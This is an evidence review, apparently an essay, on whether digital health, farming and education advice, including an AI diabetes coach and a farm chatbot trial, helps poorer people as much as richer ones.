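Digital programmes for eating and drinking look more promising for poorer people. *Digital health interventions to improve eating behaviour* (Ronteltap, Bukman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies with more than 11,000 participants. The programmes consistently improved what low-SES participants ate or drank in six studies. Results were mixed in seven, because only some habits changed or the change did not last, and there was no benefit in the other four.

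Counting studies in this way is more lenient than pooling their effects, because a programme that tries to change five habits and succeeds with one counts as a partial success. Three of the six consistent successes also compared one version of a programme with another, such as an online lesson about breakfast with the same kind of lesson in person. This shows which version works better, but not how either compares with no programme.

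Eleven of the 17 studies enrolled only low-SES people, so they could not show whether richer people would have gained more. The other six compared groups, with results in both directions. In a mobile phone coaching programme, women of lower SES were more likely than others to start eating enough vegetables. An online self-help course for problem drinkers reduced drinking in every group, but highly educated users were slightly more likely to benefit, so the course helped poorer people but may also have widened the gap. The findings of Ronteltap and colleagues do not contradict those of Western and colleagues, because most of the diet studies tested whether poorer people benefit, while the exercise analysis tested whether richer people benefit more.

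Smoking may be an exception to the pattern in exercise. *Bridging the digital health divide* (Western, Smit and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case where digital help has reduced inequality, but concludes that digital programmes too often favour affluent users. Smoking may differ because quitting saves money and doesn't require a gym, a park or spare time.

The diet studies offer some weak clues about design. Social support, such as a discussion forum, featured in three of the six consistently successful programmes and none of the four failures. Goal-setting and planning featured in two of the successes and three of the failures. Ronteltap and colleagues had too few studies to test either pattern. *Interventions to Promote Healthy Eating, Physical Activity and Smoking in Low-Income Groups*, a larger analysis of 35 trials among low-income adults, links personal contact and self-monitoring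 with better results for healthy eating, and feedback and prompts with worse ones. It includes programmes that were not digital, and none of the trials assigned these features at random. Still, the pattern is relevant to digital coaching because software replaces personal contact and can supply feedback and prompts very cheaply.

### How rarely researchers report results by income

*Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors* (Jiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 reviews of digital programmes for exercise, diet, sitting and sleep. Only six covered income, six socioeconomic status and five education, compared with 22 for age and 16 for gender.

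Even these figures overstate how often researchers consider income. Jiang and colleagues excluded 88 reviews because they covered no form of inequality. With those included, income appears in 6 of 129 reviews, or just under 5%. Reviews also counted as covering income if they only discussed it, without giving separate results for richer and poorer people.

Five of the six reviews that considered income in exercise programmes concluded that low-income people did worse. These conclusions mostly concern access to the technology and how much people used it, so they provide little evidence about effects on physical activity. Jiang and colleagues had low or very low confidence in 28 of the 35 reviews they could grade on the standard scale. Their classification of results is also rough, since they list Western and colleagues' result as "inconsistent" although it showed a clear difference between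 the groups.

### Why poorer participants might benefit less

Researchers have proposed many explanations but tested few of them. *A Scoping Review of the Mechanisms Influencing Socioeconomic Disparities in Outcomes* (Mercer, Al‐Masri and colleagues, 2026) found 24 studies that discussed why digital programmes for diet, exercise and weight might work differently for disadvantaged people. Fifteen pointed to people's surroundings and resources, twelve to motivation and ten to social influences. Seven measured a psychological mechanism, and only two formally tested whether it explained a difference in results.

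Both studies used mediation analysis, which measures how much the difference between two groups shrinks after adjusting for a possible cause. In a trial of an online weight-loss programme with 170 American women, Black women lost less weight than white women. Fewer log-ins and smaller improvements in regulating their eating accounted for part of the difference. This trial compared people by race, so its result may not apply to differences between income groups.

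The other study followed 260 American adults through a weight-loss programme with online lessons and a fitness app. People with higher incomes lost more weight. Stress statistically accounted for the whole link between income and use of the app, and for part of the link between income and weight loss. But the study did not randomly assign stress or log-ins, so other factors could explain these links. For example, long or unpredictable working hours could cause stress and also leave less time for the app.

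The remaining explanations are tentative and often come from interviews. People said that crime, traffic and missing pavements discouraged them from walking, and that slow phones made an app tedious. Money worries and family problems also took up their attention. In French interviews, people of lower social class were less comfortable tracking themselves.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the gap exists mainly because poorer users log in less often, a better-designed app could narrow it. If their streets are unsafe, the app's advice helps them less, however well they follow it. Giving people equipment is not always enough. In a programme for new mothers, women who received a computer or internet access still logged on less than women who already owned a computer. Paying people has had mixed results. Women in one study lost three times as much weight when they could earn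 a reward, but low-income participants in a Japanese trial walked less than before despite payments and a tracker.

Some studies found no gap. A trial of an app and activity tracker with 95 people in Greece and the Netherlands found no difference by SES, though it was too small to rule one out. A study of 27,248 participants in a British online weight-loss programme reported weight loss across social backgrounds, but it had no control group, so some of that loss might have happened anyway.

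### An AI coach against human coaches

The best trial of an AI coach was in people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. The Diabetes Prevention Program, a US course that helps people lose weight and exercise, usually uses human coaches. It works well, but fewer than 1% of eligible adults take part.

In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults to automated or human-led versions of the programme. The human coaches held 16 weekly remote sessions, then less frequent ones. The automated version was an app called Sweetch, which came with digital scales. It used location, calendar and movement data to tailor the content and timing of its notifications, and adjusted them based on the person's responses. To imitate ordinary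 care, the researchers did not encourage anyone to start or continue either version.

Participants counted as successful if, after a year, they had kept their blood sugar below the diabetic range and met at least one of three goals: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% and exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowering their HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) by 0.2 percentage points. The table combines the trial's main results with details from a systematic review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

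| Result | AI-led | Human-led |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Met the overall definition of success | 31.7% | 31.9% |

The researchers decided in advance to call the AI programme no worse than the human one if they could rule out a shortfall of more than 15 percentage points. They ruled out any shortfall larger than 8.2 points. The 15-point margin was generous, since it is nearly half of the human coaches' success rate.

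More people started and finished the AI programme than the human-coached one, but no more of them succeeded. For every 100 people who started, about 34 succeeded with the AI and 39 with a human coach. People who started only because the app was convenient may have been less committed, or the app may have been slightly less effective for each user. Either way, the higher uptake (u) did not bring an equal improvement in health.

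The Sweetch trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show how much either programme achieved. An earlier trial, Alive-PD, compared automated coaching by email, web and phone with usual care. According to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, HbA1c fell by 0.26 points over six months with the coaching and by 0.18 without it. The fall without coaching is close to the 0.2 points that counted as a success in the Sweetch trial, so some of that trial's successes would probably have happened without coaching.

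The abstract of the Sweetch trial gives no results by income or education. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) lists underserved patients, who may lack the time or resources for such programmes, as a subject for later research. It also discloses that the app's maker was paid for providing the service.

A follow-up analysis by Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, studied 151 people from the AI group. It found no significant difference in how often people with more and less education opened the app. But about 65% had at least a bachelor's degree and only 22 people had no education beyond high school, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. It also did not test whether users with less education gained as much as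 those with more education.

Half of the 151 people opened the app on fewer than 100 of the 330 days tracked, and use declined over the year. The third who opened it most had about 2.6 times the odds of success of the third who opened it least, though people who were already losing weight may have enjoyed checking it more. Those who used it least tended to be younger and heavier than those who used it most. Lalani and colleagues warn that automated programmes could widen health gaps if people at lower risk keep using them and people at higher risk stop.

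In a survey after a year, 50% of participants agreed that the digital scales had helped them reach their goals, but only 29% said the same of the notifications, the part of the app that relied on AI. According to EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, the researchers suggested that future AI coaches should offer more social accountability, the sense that somebody will notice whether you keep your promises.

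An LLM could imitate some of that by asking about last week's plans and discussing what went wrong. We don't know whether it would help poorer users more than notifications do. The only randomised trial in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* tested Sweetch, which coached people through notifications rather than conversation.

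## Phone advice to small farmers in Africa and India

Following farming advice may require only one purchase a season, such as a bag of lime or a better type of seed, whereas an exercise programme requires a daily change in behaviour. In six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda, text messages that cost a few cents persuaded roughly two in 100 farmers to make such a purchase. Farmers with more land or schooling did not clearly respond more than others, though a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

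### Why advisers rarely reach small farms

Most governments in poorer countries employ extension agents to visit farmers and teach them better methods, but few farmers ever meet one. *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2020) cites a national survey in which fewer than 6% of India's farming population had received information from these agents. Villages are far apart and roads are poor, so visits are expensive. Managers can't easily check what agents do, and agents with a monthly quota tend to visit whoever is easiest to reach. Local politics can also steer them towards groups with ties to the government. As a result, the farmers with most to learn are often the least likely to get a visit, a pattern similar to Tudor Hart's inverse care law.

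Farmers without an adviser ask their neighbours, listen to the radio or consult the shopkeeper who sells them pesticide and may earn a commission on it. An audit of 36 such shops near Cole and Fernando's study area found that dealers rarely fitted their advice to the farmer's pest problem and often recommended pesticides that no longer worked on the main cotton pests. Good free advice could therefore be worth a lot to these farmers, as the equaliser view predicts.

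A text message costs no more to send to a remote farm than to one beside a main road, and it can arrive in the week when the farmer has to decide. Each text costs the sender about one cent, whereas a field day, where farmers gather to look at test plots, costs about $9 per attendee. But people have to own a phone to receive texts, and in 2017 there were about 87 phone subscribers for every 100 people in Kenya and 48 in Rwanda.

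### Six experiments with text messages

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines results from six randomised experiments, which involved more than 128,000 maize farmers between 2015 and 2019. A Kenyan public research agency ran one programme, two nonprofits jointly ran two, and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells seed and fertiliser on credit, ran three. All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, a cheap powder that reduces soil acidity, and four also recommended particular fertilisers.

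Many farmers who thought their soil was too acidic did not know how to treat it. In the public agency's programme, 40% of farmers thought acidity was a serious problem on their land. Of those, 67% knew no remedy and only 4% named lime.

The researchers measured what farmers bought, using One Acre Fund's order records or discount coupons that farmers redeemed in local shops. Across the six programmes, the texts multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22 (95% confidence interval: 1.16 to 1.29). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1.22-fold rise in odds is not a rise of 22 percentage points. Among farmers who got no texts, about 13% bought lime. For them:

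odds without texts = 0.13 ÷ 0.87 = 0.149

odds with texts = 0.149 × 1.22 = 0.182

share with texts = 0.182 ÷ 1.182 = 15.4%

That is a rise of 2.4 percentage points. Fabregas and colleagues also estimated the percentage-point change directly and got 2 points (interval 1 to 3). The rise was smaller where few people used lime to begin with. In Rwanda, use rose by 0.6 points from a base of 4%, and in the largest Kenyan programme it rose by 2.4 points from 32%.

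A programme of three texts costs 3 cents per farmer, or 0.3 cents if the sender buys texts in bulk. At the higher price, persuading one more farmer to try lime costs about $1.50. Field days in the same region cost $38 to $46 per farmer persuaded, even when only a fifth of their cost is attributed to teaching about lime.

The gain to farmers is also small. Fabregas and colleagues estimated it from the extra lime and fertiliser that farmers bought and the effect of these on profit in earlier field trials, without measuring harvests themselves. The gain was 32 cents per farmer texted per season, 25 of them from lime. If the whole gain from lime went to the two farmers in a hundred who bought it because of the texts, each would make about $12. The often quoted benefit of $46 for every dollar spent assumes bulk prices and leaves out the fixed cost of designing and running the programme. Including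 fixed costs reduces the benefit to between $4 and $14 per dollar.

### What made the texts work better

Several of the experiments also compared different versions of the messages.

| Change to the programme | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|
| One more text about lime | Odds 3% higher in Kenya and 5% higher in Rwanda, mostly from the second text |
| Details of local soil, quantities or expected harvests | No detectable difference |
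| Appeals to urgency, self-confidence or what neighbours do | No consistent difference |
| "Your family" in place of "you" | Odds of buying lime 9% lower |
| A phone call from a field officer as well as texts | No detectable difference |
| Texts again in the next season | Odds 29% higher than with no texts at all |

Farmers who got texts for only one season were hardly more likely than others to buy lime the next season (their odds were 6% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect). If the texts worked mainly by teaching, the effect should have lasted, because people don't usually forget what lime is for within a year. In one programme, farmers who got detailed texts learned more about lime than farmers who got simple ones, but were no more likely to buy it. Fabregas and colleagues suggest that the texts worked partly as well-timed reminders.

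The main advantages of AI advisers over a text message are detail and conversation, and the experiments found no measurable benefit from either, which is somewhat discouraging. However, the field officers who phoned could only explain what the texts already said, and whether to try a bag of lime is a fairly simple question. A farmer whose crop is dying of an unknown disease needs a diagnosis, which a reminder can't provide.

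Farmers also showed little interest in asking questions. One Acre Fund gave the farmers it texted a free hotline for questions about lime, and fewer than 1% called it. In another programme, 13% accepted the offer of a call from a field officer. One Acre Fund's clients could already ask its field staff, so farmers with no other adviser might have used the hotline more. Still, a chatbot is more like the hotline than the texts, because farmers have to ask it for advice.

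### Farmers without phones

In Rwanda, about 46% of the 202,972 farmers on One Acre Fund's lists had no registered phone. The researchers designed the experiment to test whether advice would reach these farmers through their neighbours.

One Acre Fund's clients belong to groups of about ten. The researchers randomly divided nearly 21,000 groups into three sets. In the first set nobody got texts, in the second every farmer with a phone got them, and in the third a random half of the farmers with phones did. The researchers could then compare farmers in the first set with two kinds of farmers who got no texts themselves but whose group mates did. Some had no phone, and others had a phone but were in the half that wasn't texted.

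Among farmers without phones, the share who bought lime rose by 0.3 percentage points, from about 2%. Among the phone owners who were left out, it rose by 0.4 points. Both results are fragile because they are statistically significant only after adjusting for the farmers' other characteristics. One Acre Fund's two Kenyan programmes showed no clear sign of spillovers.

If the estimates are right, lime use rose by 0.6 points among phone owners who got texts and by about 0.3 points among farmers without phones, so the absolute gap grew by about 0.3 points. The ratio between the two groups' lime use stayed close to two to one. Farmers without phones therefore seem to have received part of the benefit through conversation, at least within groups that already met to discuss farming.

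### Whether better-off farmers responded more

Fabregas and colleagues report little evidence that the effect depended on a farmer's gender, age, education or farm size. Their online appendix (2024) gives the estimates, which vary a lot in precision. The table shows how much more each group responded to advice about lime than other farmers did. The intervals come from the appendix's standard errors.

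| Group | Difference in effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Larger farms | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Finished primary school | 1.3 | −2.6 to 5.2 |
| Women | −1.0 | −3.0 to 1.0 |
| Had used lime before | 1.4 | −0.6 to 3.4 |
| Had heard of lime before | 3.9 | 0.0 to 7.8 |

The result for farm size is the most informative because it uses all six programmes. It rules out a difference of more than 0.8 points in either direction, but the effect on smaller farms was only 1.3 points, so larger farms could still have responded about 60% more. The result for schooling comes from fewer than 10,000 farmers and is consistent with either view of free advice, so it does not prove that education makes no difference.

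The last row conflicts with the article, which says that having heard of lime made no difference to purchases. In the appendix, the effect was 5.4 points among farmers who had already heard of lime and 1.5 among those who had not. The knowledge gap hypothesis would predict this difference. But the researchers made twelve such comparisons across lime and fertiliser, and if these were independent, at least one would look this strong by chance nearly half the time.

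The samples also leave out many of the poorest farmers. Farmers needed a phone to get the texts, and most participants were already customers of One Acre Fund or of shops that sell farm supplies. Only the public agency recruited door to door. Its texts had no detectable effect on lime purchases, but with 773 farmers and two messages about lime, the trial could easily have missed an effect.

Following this advice cost little. On average, farmers who got texts spent less than a dollar more on lime than those who did not, and the two nonprofits suggested trying it on a small part of the field first. A farmer with almost no savings could do that, which may be one reason farm size made so little difference.

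### A voice service for cotton farmers in India

Cole and Fernando tested a more ambitious service, Avaaj Otalo, with 1,200 cotton-growing households in the Indian state of Gujarat. The farmers had about four years of schooling on average, so the service used recorded speech instead of text. Every week it sent them an automated call about the weather, pests and crops. They could also phone a free line to record a question for an agronomist and hear the answers other farmers had received.

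The researchers gave two-thirds of the households, chosen by lottery, free access for two years. Half of these also got a short in-person training session each year, but the training rarely changed the results, so Cole and Fernando mostly report the two groups together.

Demand was much higher than for One Acre Fund's hotline. Nearly 90% of farmers with access called the line at least once, and 40% asked a question. The average farmer used the service for about seven hours over the two years, including about four listening to the weekly calls. Those calls probably reminded farmers of the line, and the researchers also phoned many of them every other week to encourage them to use it. Pests can also attack cotton suddenly, which gives farmers urgent questions.

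The busiest tenth of users accounted for 70% of the time farmers spent on calls they made themselves, while time spent listening to the weekly calls they received was spread more evenly. If AI advice follows the same pattern, a service that only answers questions could mainly help a small group of enthusiasts.

Farmers with access changed how they grew cotton. An index of recommended practices rose by about 0.12 standard deviations, and the shares using a recommended seed and a recommended pesticide each rose by about 6 percentage points. Cole and Fernando advise some caution about these changes because they tested many outcomes, and the results are not statistically significant after correcting for that.

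The study found no systematic gain in yield or profit. Earlier drafts of the paper reported higher yields, but the later version does not support that claim. The advice may still have helped, because the study could reliably detect only increases of at least 11.5% in cotton yields or 17.5% in profits. A review of six studies of digital farm advice found an average yield gain of about 4%, with an interval from zero to 8%.

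Farmers could have gained or lost money, depending on where in that range the true effect lies. Those with access spent about $30 a year more on inputs, especially seeds and irrigation. Cole and Fernando calculate that a 4% rise in yields would leave a farmer $77 better off after paying for the inputs. If yields did not rise, the farmer would have lost the $30.

### Differences by income and education

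Farmers in the higher-income half were no more likely to call the line than poorer farmers, but those who had access spent about an hour longer on their own calls. Their index of cotton practices also rose by 0.24 standard deviations more than that of poorer farmers, whose practices did not change on average. This fits the amplifier view, because better seeds and more irrigation cost money. But the 95% interval for the difference in practices runs from about −0.03 to 0.50, so it could be due to chance, and the richer half did not gain noticeably more profit.

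The pattern was reversed when farmers were compared by education. The service raised profits by about 7% of the average among farmers with less schooling, while profits fell by about 3% among those with more. Cole and Fernando do not find this persuasive either, because the study was too small to measure profits well. Schooling made no clear difference to how much farmers used the service or how they farmed.

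Charging farmers the full cost of the service would have shut most of them out. At the end of the study, the researchers offered nine-month subscriptions at different prices. About 85% of farmers accepted at 67 cents, but only 7% did at $4. On average, farmers were willing to pay just under $2, while running the service for nine months had cost about $7 per farmer. Even with no running costs, a company maximizing its profit would have charged about $3 and reached only a quarter of the farmers. A similar service with almost 600,000 users later cost about $2 per farmer per year, so a government or charity could more easily afford to provide it for free.

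### How advice spread among neighbours

Using the same experiment, Fernando (2021), in *Seeking the treated*, found that farmers with a phone adviser relied less on their neighbours' advice but discussed farming just as often. They were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to share information with other farmers and 7.9 points more likely to recommend a seed, fertiliser or other input.

Farmers without the service noticed who had it. At the start, the researchers asked everyone to name the three people they discussed farming with most often. Among farmers without access, those who had named someone who later got the service were almost 15 percentage points more likely than the rest to start talking regularly with another person who had it. They were also willing to pay 46% more for a subscription, about the same increase as among farmers who had used the service themselves.

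It is less clear whether this helped the neighbours' farms. Cole and Fernando found that farmers outside the study lost about 4% less cotton to pests if more of the participants who named them as contacts had the service. But farmers in the comparison group did not change their inputs when their contacts had access. Farmers can benefit in this way only if they know someone with the service, and neither study tested whether the poorest farmers in a village are as well connected as the rest.

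### AI advisers for farmers

AI could make a service like Avaaj Otalo much cheaper, because software would answer the questions that agronomists answered in Gujarat. One of the largest tests is a randomised trial of Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the development organisation Digital Green. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers the trial, with a planned 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya.

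The trial divides the villages into four equal groups. Farmers in one group get the app, those in another watch a short video about a local farmer meant to raise their ambitions, those in a third get both, and those in the last get neither. Everyone in a village gets the same treatment, which makes farmers less likely to pass advice to neighbours in the comparison group. Staff help farmers download the app and show them how to phrase questions, so the results may overstate how much farmers would use it on their own.

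The trial's main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Harvests, income and food security are secondary outcomes. The public registration lists no comparison between richer and poorer farmers. The programme runs until December 31, 2026 and the trial until March 2027, so there are no final results yet. Another trial of Farmer.Chat covers 317 kebeles (small local districts) in Ethiopia, and one in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh compares advice that farmers look up themselves with advice that an agent delivers.

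### Why advertised profit gains look so large

Promoters of some AI farm tools already quote large increases in profit. These figures usually can't be compared with results from randomised trials, and the studies of phone advice show how such figures can mislead.

Weather is one reason. If a company compares its customers' profits before and after they got the tool, a year of good rain will look like a benefit of the advice. Even a randomised trial can give erratic results from one season to the next, so reporting only one year can mislead. In Gujarat, yields of cumin, a minor crop in the study, were significantly lower among farmers with the service after one year and higher after two.

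Farmers may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. In one of the Kenyan programmes, the texts appeared to raise the share of farmers who followed the advice on lime by 7.4 percentage points when measured by survey, but by only 3.1 points when measured by coupons redeemed. Some farmers had probably bought lime elsewhere, but those who said they had used lime without redeeming a coupon were more likely than other buyers to name a shop that had none in stock (17% against 9%).

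Many farm programmes combine advice with loans, cheaper inputs, soil tests or a guaranteed buyer, and the results of the whole package are then attributed to the advice. The other parts can matter much more than the advice. When One Acre Fund paid its field officers 50 cents for every farmer who bought lime, purchases rose by 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for text messages.

Finally, a company may report the average gain among only its active users, which is the problem Reuter raised about Wealthfront's clients. Fabregas and colleagues instead counted everyone a programme texted, including people who never read the texts. In four of the programmes, 54% to 92% of these farmers remembered getting farm advice by text.

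## Information about schooling and student aid

A teenager who takes advice to stay in school gives up several years of wages, whereas a farmer can try lime on a corner of a field for very little money. In the Dominican Republic, telling boys what secondary school graduates earn kept better-off boys in school longer but had no effect on how long the poorest stayed, even though their beliefs about earnings changed just as much. In the United States, information about colleges and student aid has usually had no effect by itself. More low-income students went to college when somebody completed the aid form with them, and more went to a top university when it promised them free tuition before they applied.

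### What Dominican boys thought school was worth

Around 2001, 80% to 90% of young Dominicans finished primary school, which was compulsory, but only 25% to 30% finished secondary school. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, tested whether some students left school because they underestimated how much more they would earn by staying. Nobody had published reliable earnings figures, so Jensen first surveyed 1,500 households in the country's larger towns and cities. Men aged 30 to 40 who had stopped after secondary school earned an average of 4,479 pesos a month (about $270). Those who had stopped after primary school earned 3,180, or 1,299 less.

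Jensen then interviewed 2,250 boys in eighth grade, the last year of primary school, at 150 schools. The boys estimated what they would earn at a given age with and without secondary school. On average they expected a difference of 329 pesos, a quarter of the real difference, and 42% expected none. More than 70% said they knew about earnings mainly from people in their own community. A boy whose neighbours all left school at 14 has little chance to see how much more people earn with a longer education, so on the equaliser view, poor boys should have had the most to gain from the facts.

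At half of the schools, chosen at random, the interviewer finished by reading out the average earnings at each level of education and the difference between them, then repeated the figures. Four to six months later, these boys expected secondary school to pay much more than before. Jensen's estimates imply that the gain they expected rose by about 300 pesos relative to boys at the other schools, but it was still well below the real difference.

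Over the next four years, the boys who had heard the figures completed 0.20 more years of school on average. The increase was 0.33 years for the least poor boys and zero for the poorest. Both groups had raised their expectations by the same amount, so the poorest boys had received the advice and believed it. But they did not act on it (a), probably because their families needed their wages or could not borrow to replace them. Free information therefore widened the schooling gap between the two groups by about a third of a year, as the amplifier view predicts.

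The "least poor" families were only less poor than others in the sample, where household income averaged about 3,500 pesos ($210) a month, so the experiment does not show how rich families would have responded. Chance could also account for some of the difference between the two groups. Jensen left out girls because most of those in preliminary discussions expected never to have a job and would not guess what one might pay.

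The information increased schooling at low cost. *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, puts the gain at 0.23 years of schooling per $100 spent, or about $435 for each extra year. It adds that the poorest children may also need help with the costs of school. Even for the others, beliefs about the returns to schooling were only part of the problem. Among boys who had not heard the figures, those who expected 1,000 pesos more from secondary school were only 9 percentage points more likely to finish it.

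### Brochures for high-achieving American students

American teenagers lack a different kind of information, about what college would cost them. Selective colleges advertise high prices but often give students from poor families such large grants that these students would pay less there than at ordinary colleges. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the University of Michigan, the state's most selective public university. After grants, a student whose family earned less than $30,000 paid $3,249 a year there, including living expenses, compared with $12,316 at the much less selective Eastern Michigan University. Yet most low-income students with excellent grades never apply to a selective college.

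*Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students* (Hoxby and Turner, 2013) traces this partly to geography. Colleges send recruiters to schools and cities with many strong students, and school counsellors there know how to apply to selective colleges. But most high-achieving students from poor families are scattered, and many are the only one in their school. Colleges can't afford to send a recruiter to visit each of them, but they can send each one a letter.

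The experiment involved 39,677 students with top grades and test scores, including a comparison group of 7,749 who received nothing. The full package cost about $6 per student. It explained how to apply, compared what different colleges would really cost a student like the recipient, and included application fee waivers that required no paperwork. According to Dynarski and colleagues, it raised the share of students enrolling in a selective college by 5 percentage points, from 29%. Students who received it also earned first-year grades as good as the comparison group's, despite competing with stronger classmates.

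Many families threw the package away because they had never heard of the organisation that sent it. Hoxby and Turner therefore expected a larger effect if the package came from an organisation families trusted, such as the College Board.

The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, then tried something similar on a much larger scale. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with about 785,000 students due to finish high school in 2016 and 2017. They came from low- and middle-income families and had test scores in the top half of the country. Some were mailed brochures with a personal list of twelve colleges: six ambitious choices, four good matches and two safe ones. Others got the brochures plus extras such as text reminders, fee waivers or a little online advice. The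 largest group got only emails with links to a website.

The campaign had no effect on where students enrolled. The estimated change in the share attending a four-year college was 0.0 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a rise of more than 0.4 points from a base of 64.5%. The students did not choose more selective colleges either. About a third of those in the campaign looked at the material prepared for them on the website, so the campaign did not fail simply because nobody saw the material. All the researchers worked for the College Board at the time, so they are unlikely to have been biased toward finding bad news.

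Several differences between the experiments might explain the results. Hoxby and Turner wrote to a small group of top-scoring students, whereas most of the College Board's students had lower scores and received only emails. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the College Board posted brochures to most of the high achievers in its campaign and to more than 100,000 other students. Students in the comparison group could also use most of the same website, and some may have found the information themselves. Gurantz and colleagues emphasise that students who apply to a better college still need to be admitted and offered enough aid, and sending them a brochure doesn't secure either. They suspect that many students need individual counselling.

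Other trials had results similar to the College Board's. Dynarski and colleagues cite two mailings that had no effect, one in Michigan about the cost and quality of colleges and one in Texas about tax relief for college expenses. Hoxby and Turner's success now looks like the exception.

### Eight minutes with a tax preparer

American students must complete the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA) to get a federal grant or loan for college. At the time of the next experiment, the form had more than 100 questions, covering earnings, savings, benefits and drug convictions. It also warned applicants that false answers could lead to a fine or prison. Families with complicated finances and no experience of college could easily give up.

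Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, noticed that tax preparers already ask for much of the same information. They worked with H&R Block, a company that fills in tax returns for a fee, at 156 offices in Ohio and North Carolina. Customers could take part if their family earned less than $45,000 and had a member aged 15 to 30 without a bachelor's degree. J-PAL's summary, which has the same title, gives the total as 26,162 people and describes what each of three randomly chosen groups received:

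- **Help and information:** Software copied answers from the tax return into the aid form, and the tax preparer asked the remaining questions. This took about eight minutes. H&R Block then offered to submit the form. The family also got a printout that estimated its aid and listed tuition prices at four nearby public colleges.
- **Information only:** The family got a personal estimate of its aid, a list of nearby tuition prices and encouragement to complete the form, but no help with it.
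- **Comparison group:** The family got a general brochure about college and financial aid.

Help with the student aid form made a large difference to high school seniors and recent graduates who still depended on their parents. It also led many independent adults who had never been to college to submit the form, but few of them enrolled.

| Result | Young dependants: comparison group | Young dependants: with help | Independent adults: comparison group | Independent adults: with help |
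|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the aid form | 39.9% | 55.6% | 16.1% | 42.8% |
| Enrolled in college | 34.2% | 42.3% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Received a Pell Grant (federal aid for students in need) | 29.6% | 40.2% | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| Average federal grants | $2,360 | $3,126 | $815 | $988 |

The effect on the younger group lasted. Within three years of the experiment, 36% of high school seniors whose parents received help had completed two years of college, versus 28% of the comparison group. Some students in the first group would have started college a year later without the help, so part of the gain came from starting sooner.

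Families who received only information did not do measurably better than the comparison group, even though their aid estimates were personal and came from a professional who had just looked at their finances. Families who received help also got this kind of estimate, so the experiment can't show whether help would have worked as well without the information.

For every 100 young dependants, a tax preparer's help with the aid form led about 16 more to submit it and 8 more to go to college. For every 100 adults who had never been to college, it led about 27 more to submit the form but only 1 or 2 more to enrol. The form seems to have been a major obstacle for the young dependants, while the adults had other obstacles that a tax preparer couldn't remove, perhaps including jobs and children. Among adults who had already spent some time in college, help increased aid applications by 19.5 percentage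 points but did not change enrolment.

The service cost $88 per participant, about fifteen times as much as Hoxby and Turner's package. That is about $1,100 for each extra young dependant who enrolled, or $8,750 over two years if the additional student aid counts as a cost. J-PAL reports that automation would probably make the service cheaper. An AI agent that completes the aid form would do more of the tax preparer's job than a chatbot that explains it, since the chatbot gives a family something like the printout.

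### A promise of money that students could already get

Low-income students admitted to the University of Michigan usually paid no tuition, but they only found this out after they had applied, completed the aid forms and won a place. The university's staff and Dynarski and colleagues designed an offer to reach students before they applied. In September 2015 and 2016, the university sent brightly coloured packages to students around the start of their last year of high school. It promised them four years of free tuition if they won a place, with no aid forms required. Each package cost about $10 to produce and send.

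The university used state records to choose the recipients in advance. They had good grades and test scores, and their family incomes were low enough to qualify them for free or cheaper school meals. The study covered 3,910 such students. In a given year, either all of them at a school got the offer or all of them got the university's usual recruitment material.

The offer raised the share of students who applied from 26% to 68% and the share who enrolled from 12% to 27%. It did this while giving students almost no extra money. About 90% of similar students in earlier years had received enough in grants to cover tuition. Students who enrolled with the offer got slightly smaller grants in their first year than those who enrolled without it ($23,907 compared with $24,566), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

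A follow-up, *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), finds that six years after high school, the offer had not changed the share of these students with a bachelor's degree, which was about 63% in both groups. But it raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college from 14% to 26%. It also seems to have helped some finish sooner. The share who earned a degree within four years was 4 percentage points higher with the offer, although the 95% interval just includes zero.

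The graduates are still too young for their own earnings to be very informative, so Burland and colleagues projected their earnings from the average for students from each college. Eight years after starting college, students who attended the University of Michigan because of the offer should earn about $16,300 a year more than the $62,300 they would have earned otherwise. Some of that difference reflects who attends each college rather than the college's effect on their earnings. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate an earnings gain of 18% to 25%.

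The follow-up also corrects the earlier study in two ways. In 2021, Dynarski and colleagues reported that the offer had persuaded some students to go to college who otherwise would not have gone, and predicted that it would raise the number of graduates. Colleges have since corrected their enrolment records, which now show that 90% of both groups went to college. The offer therefore changed where students went to college but not whether they went. Most of the students who switched colleges would have graduated anyway.

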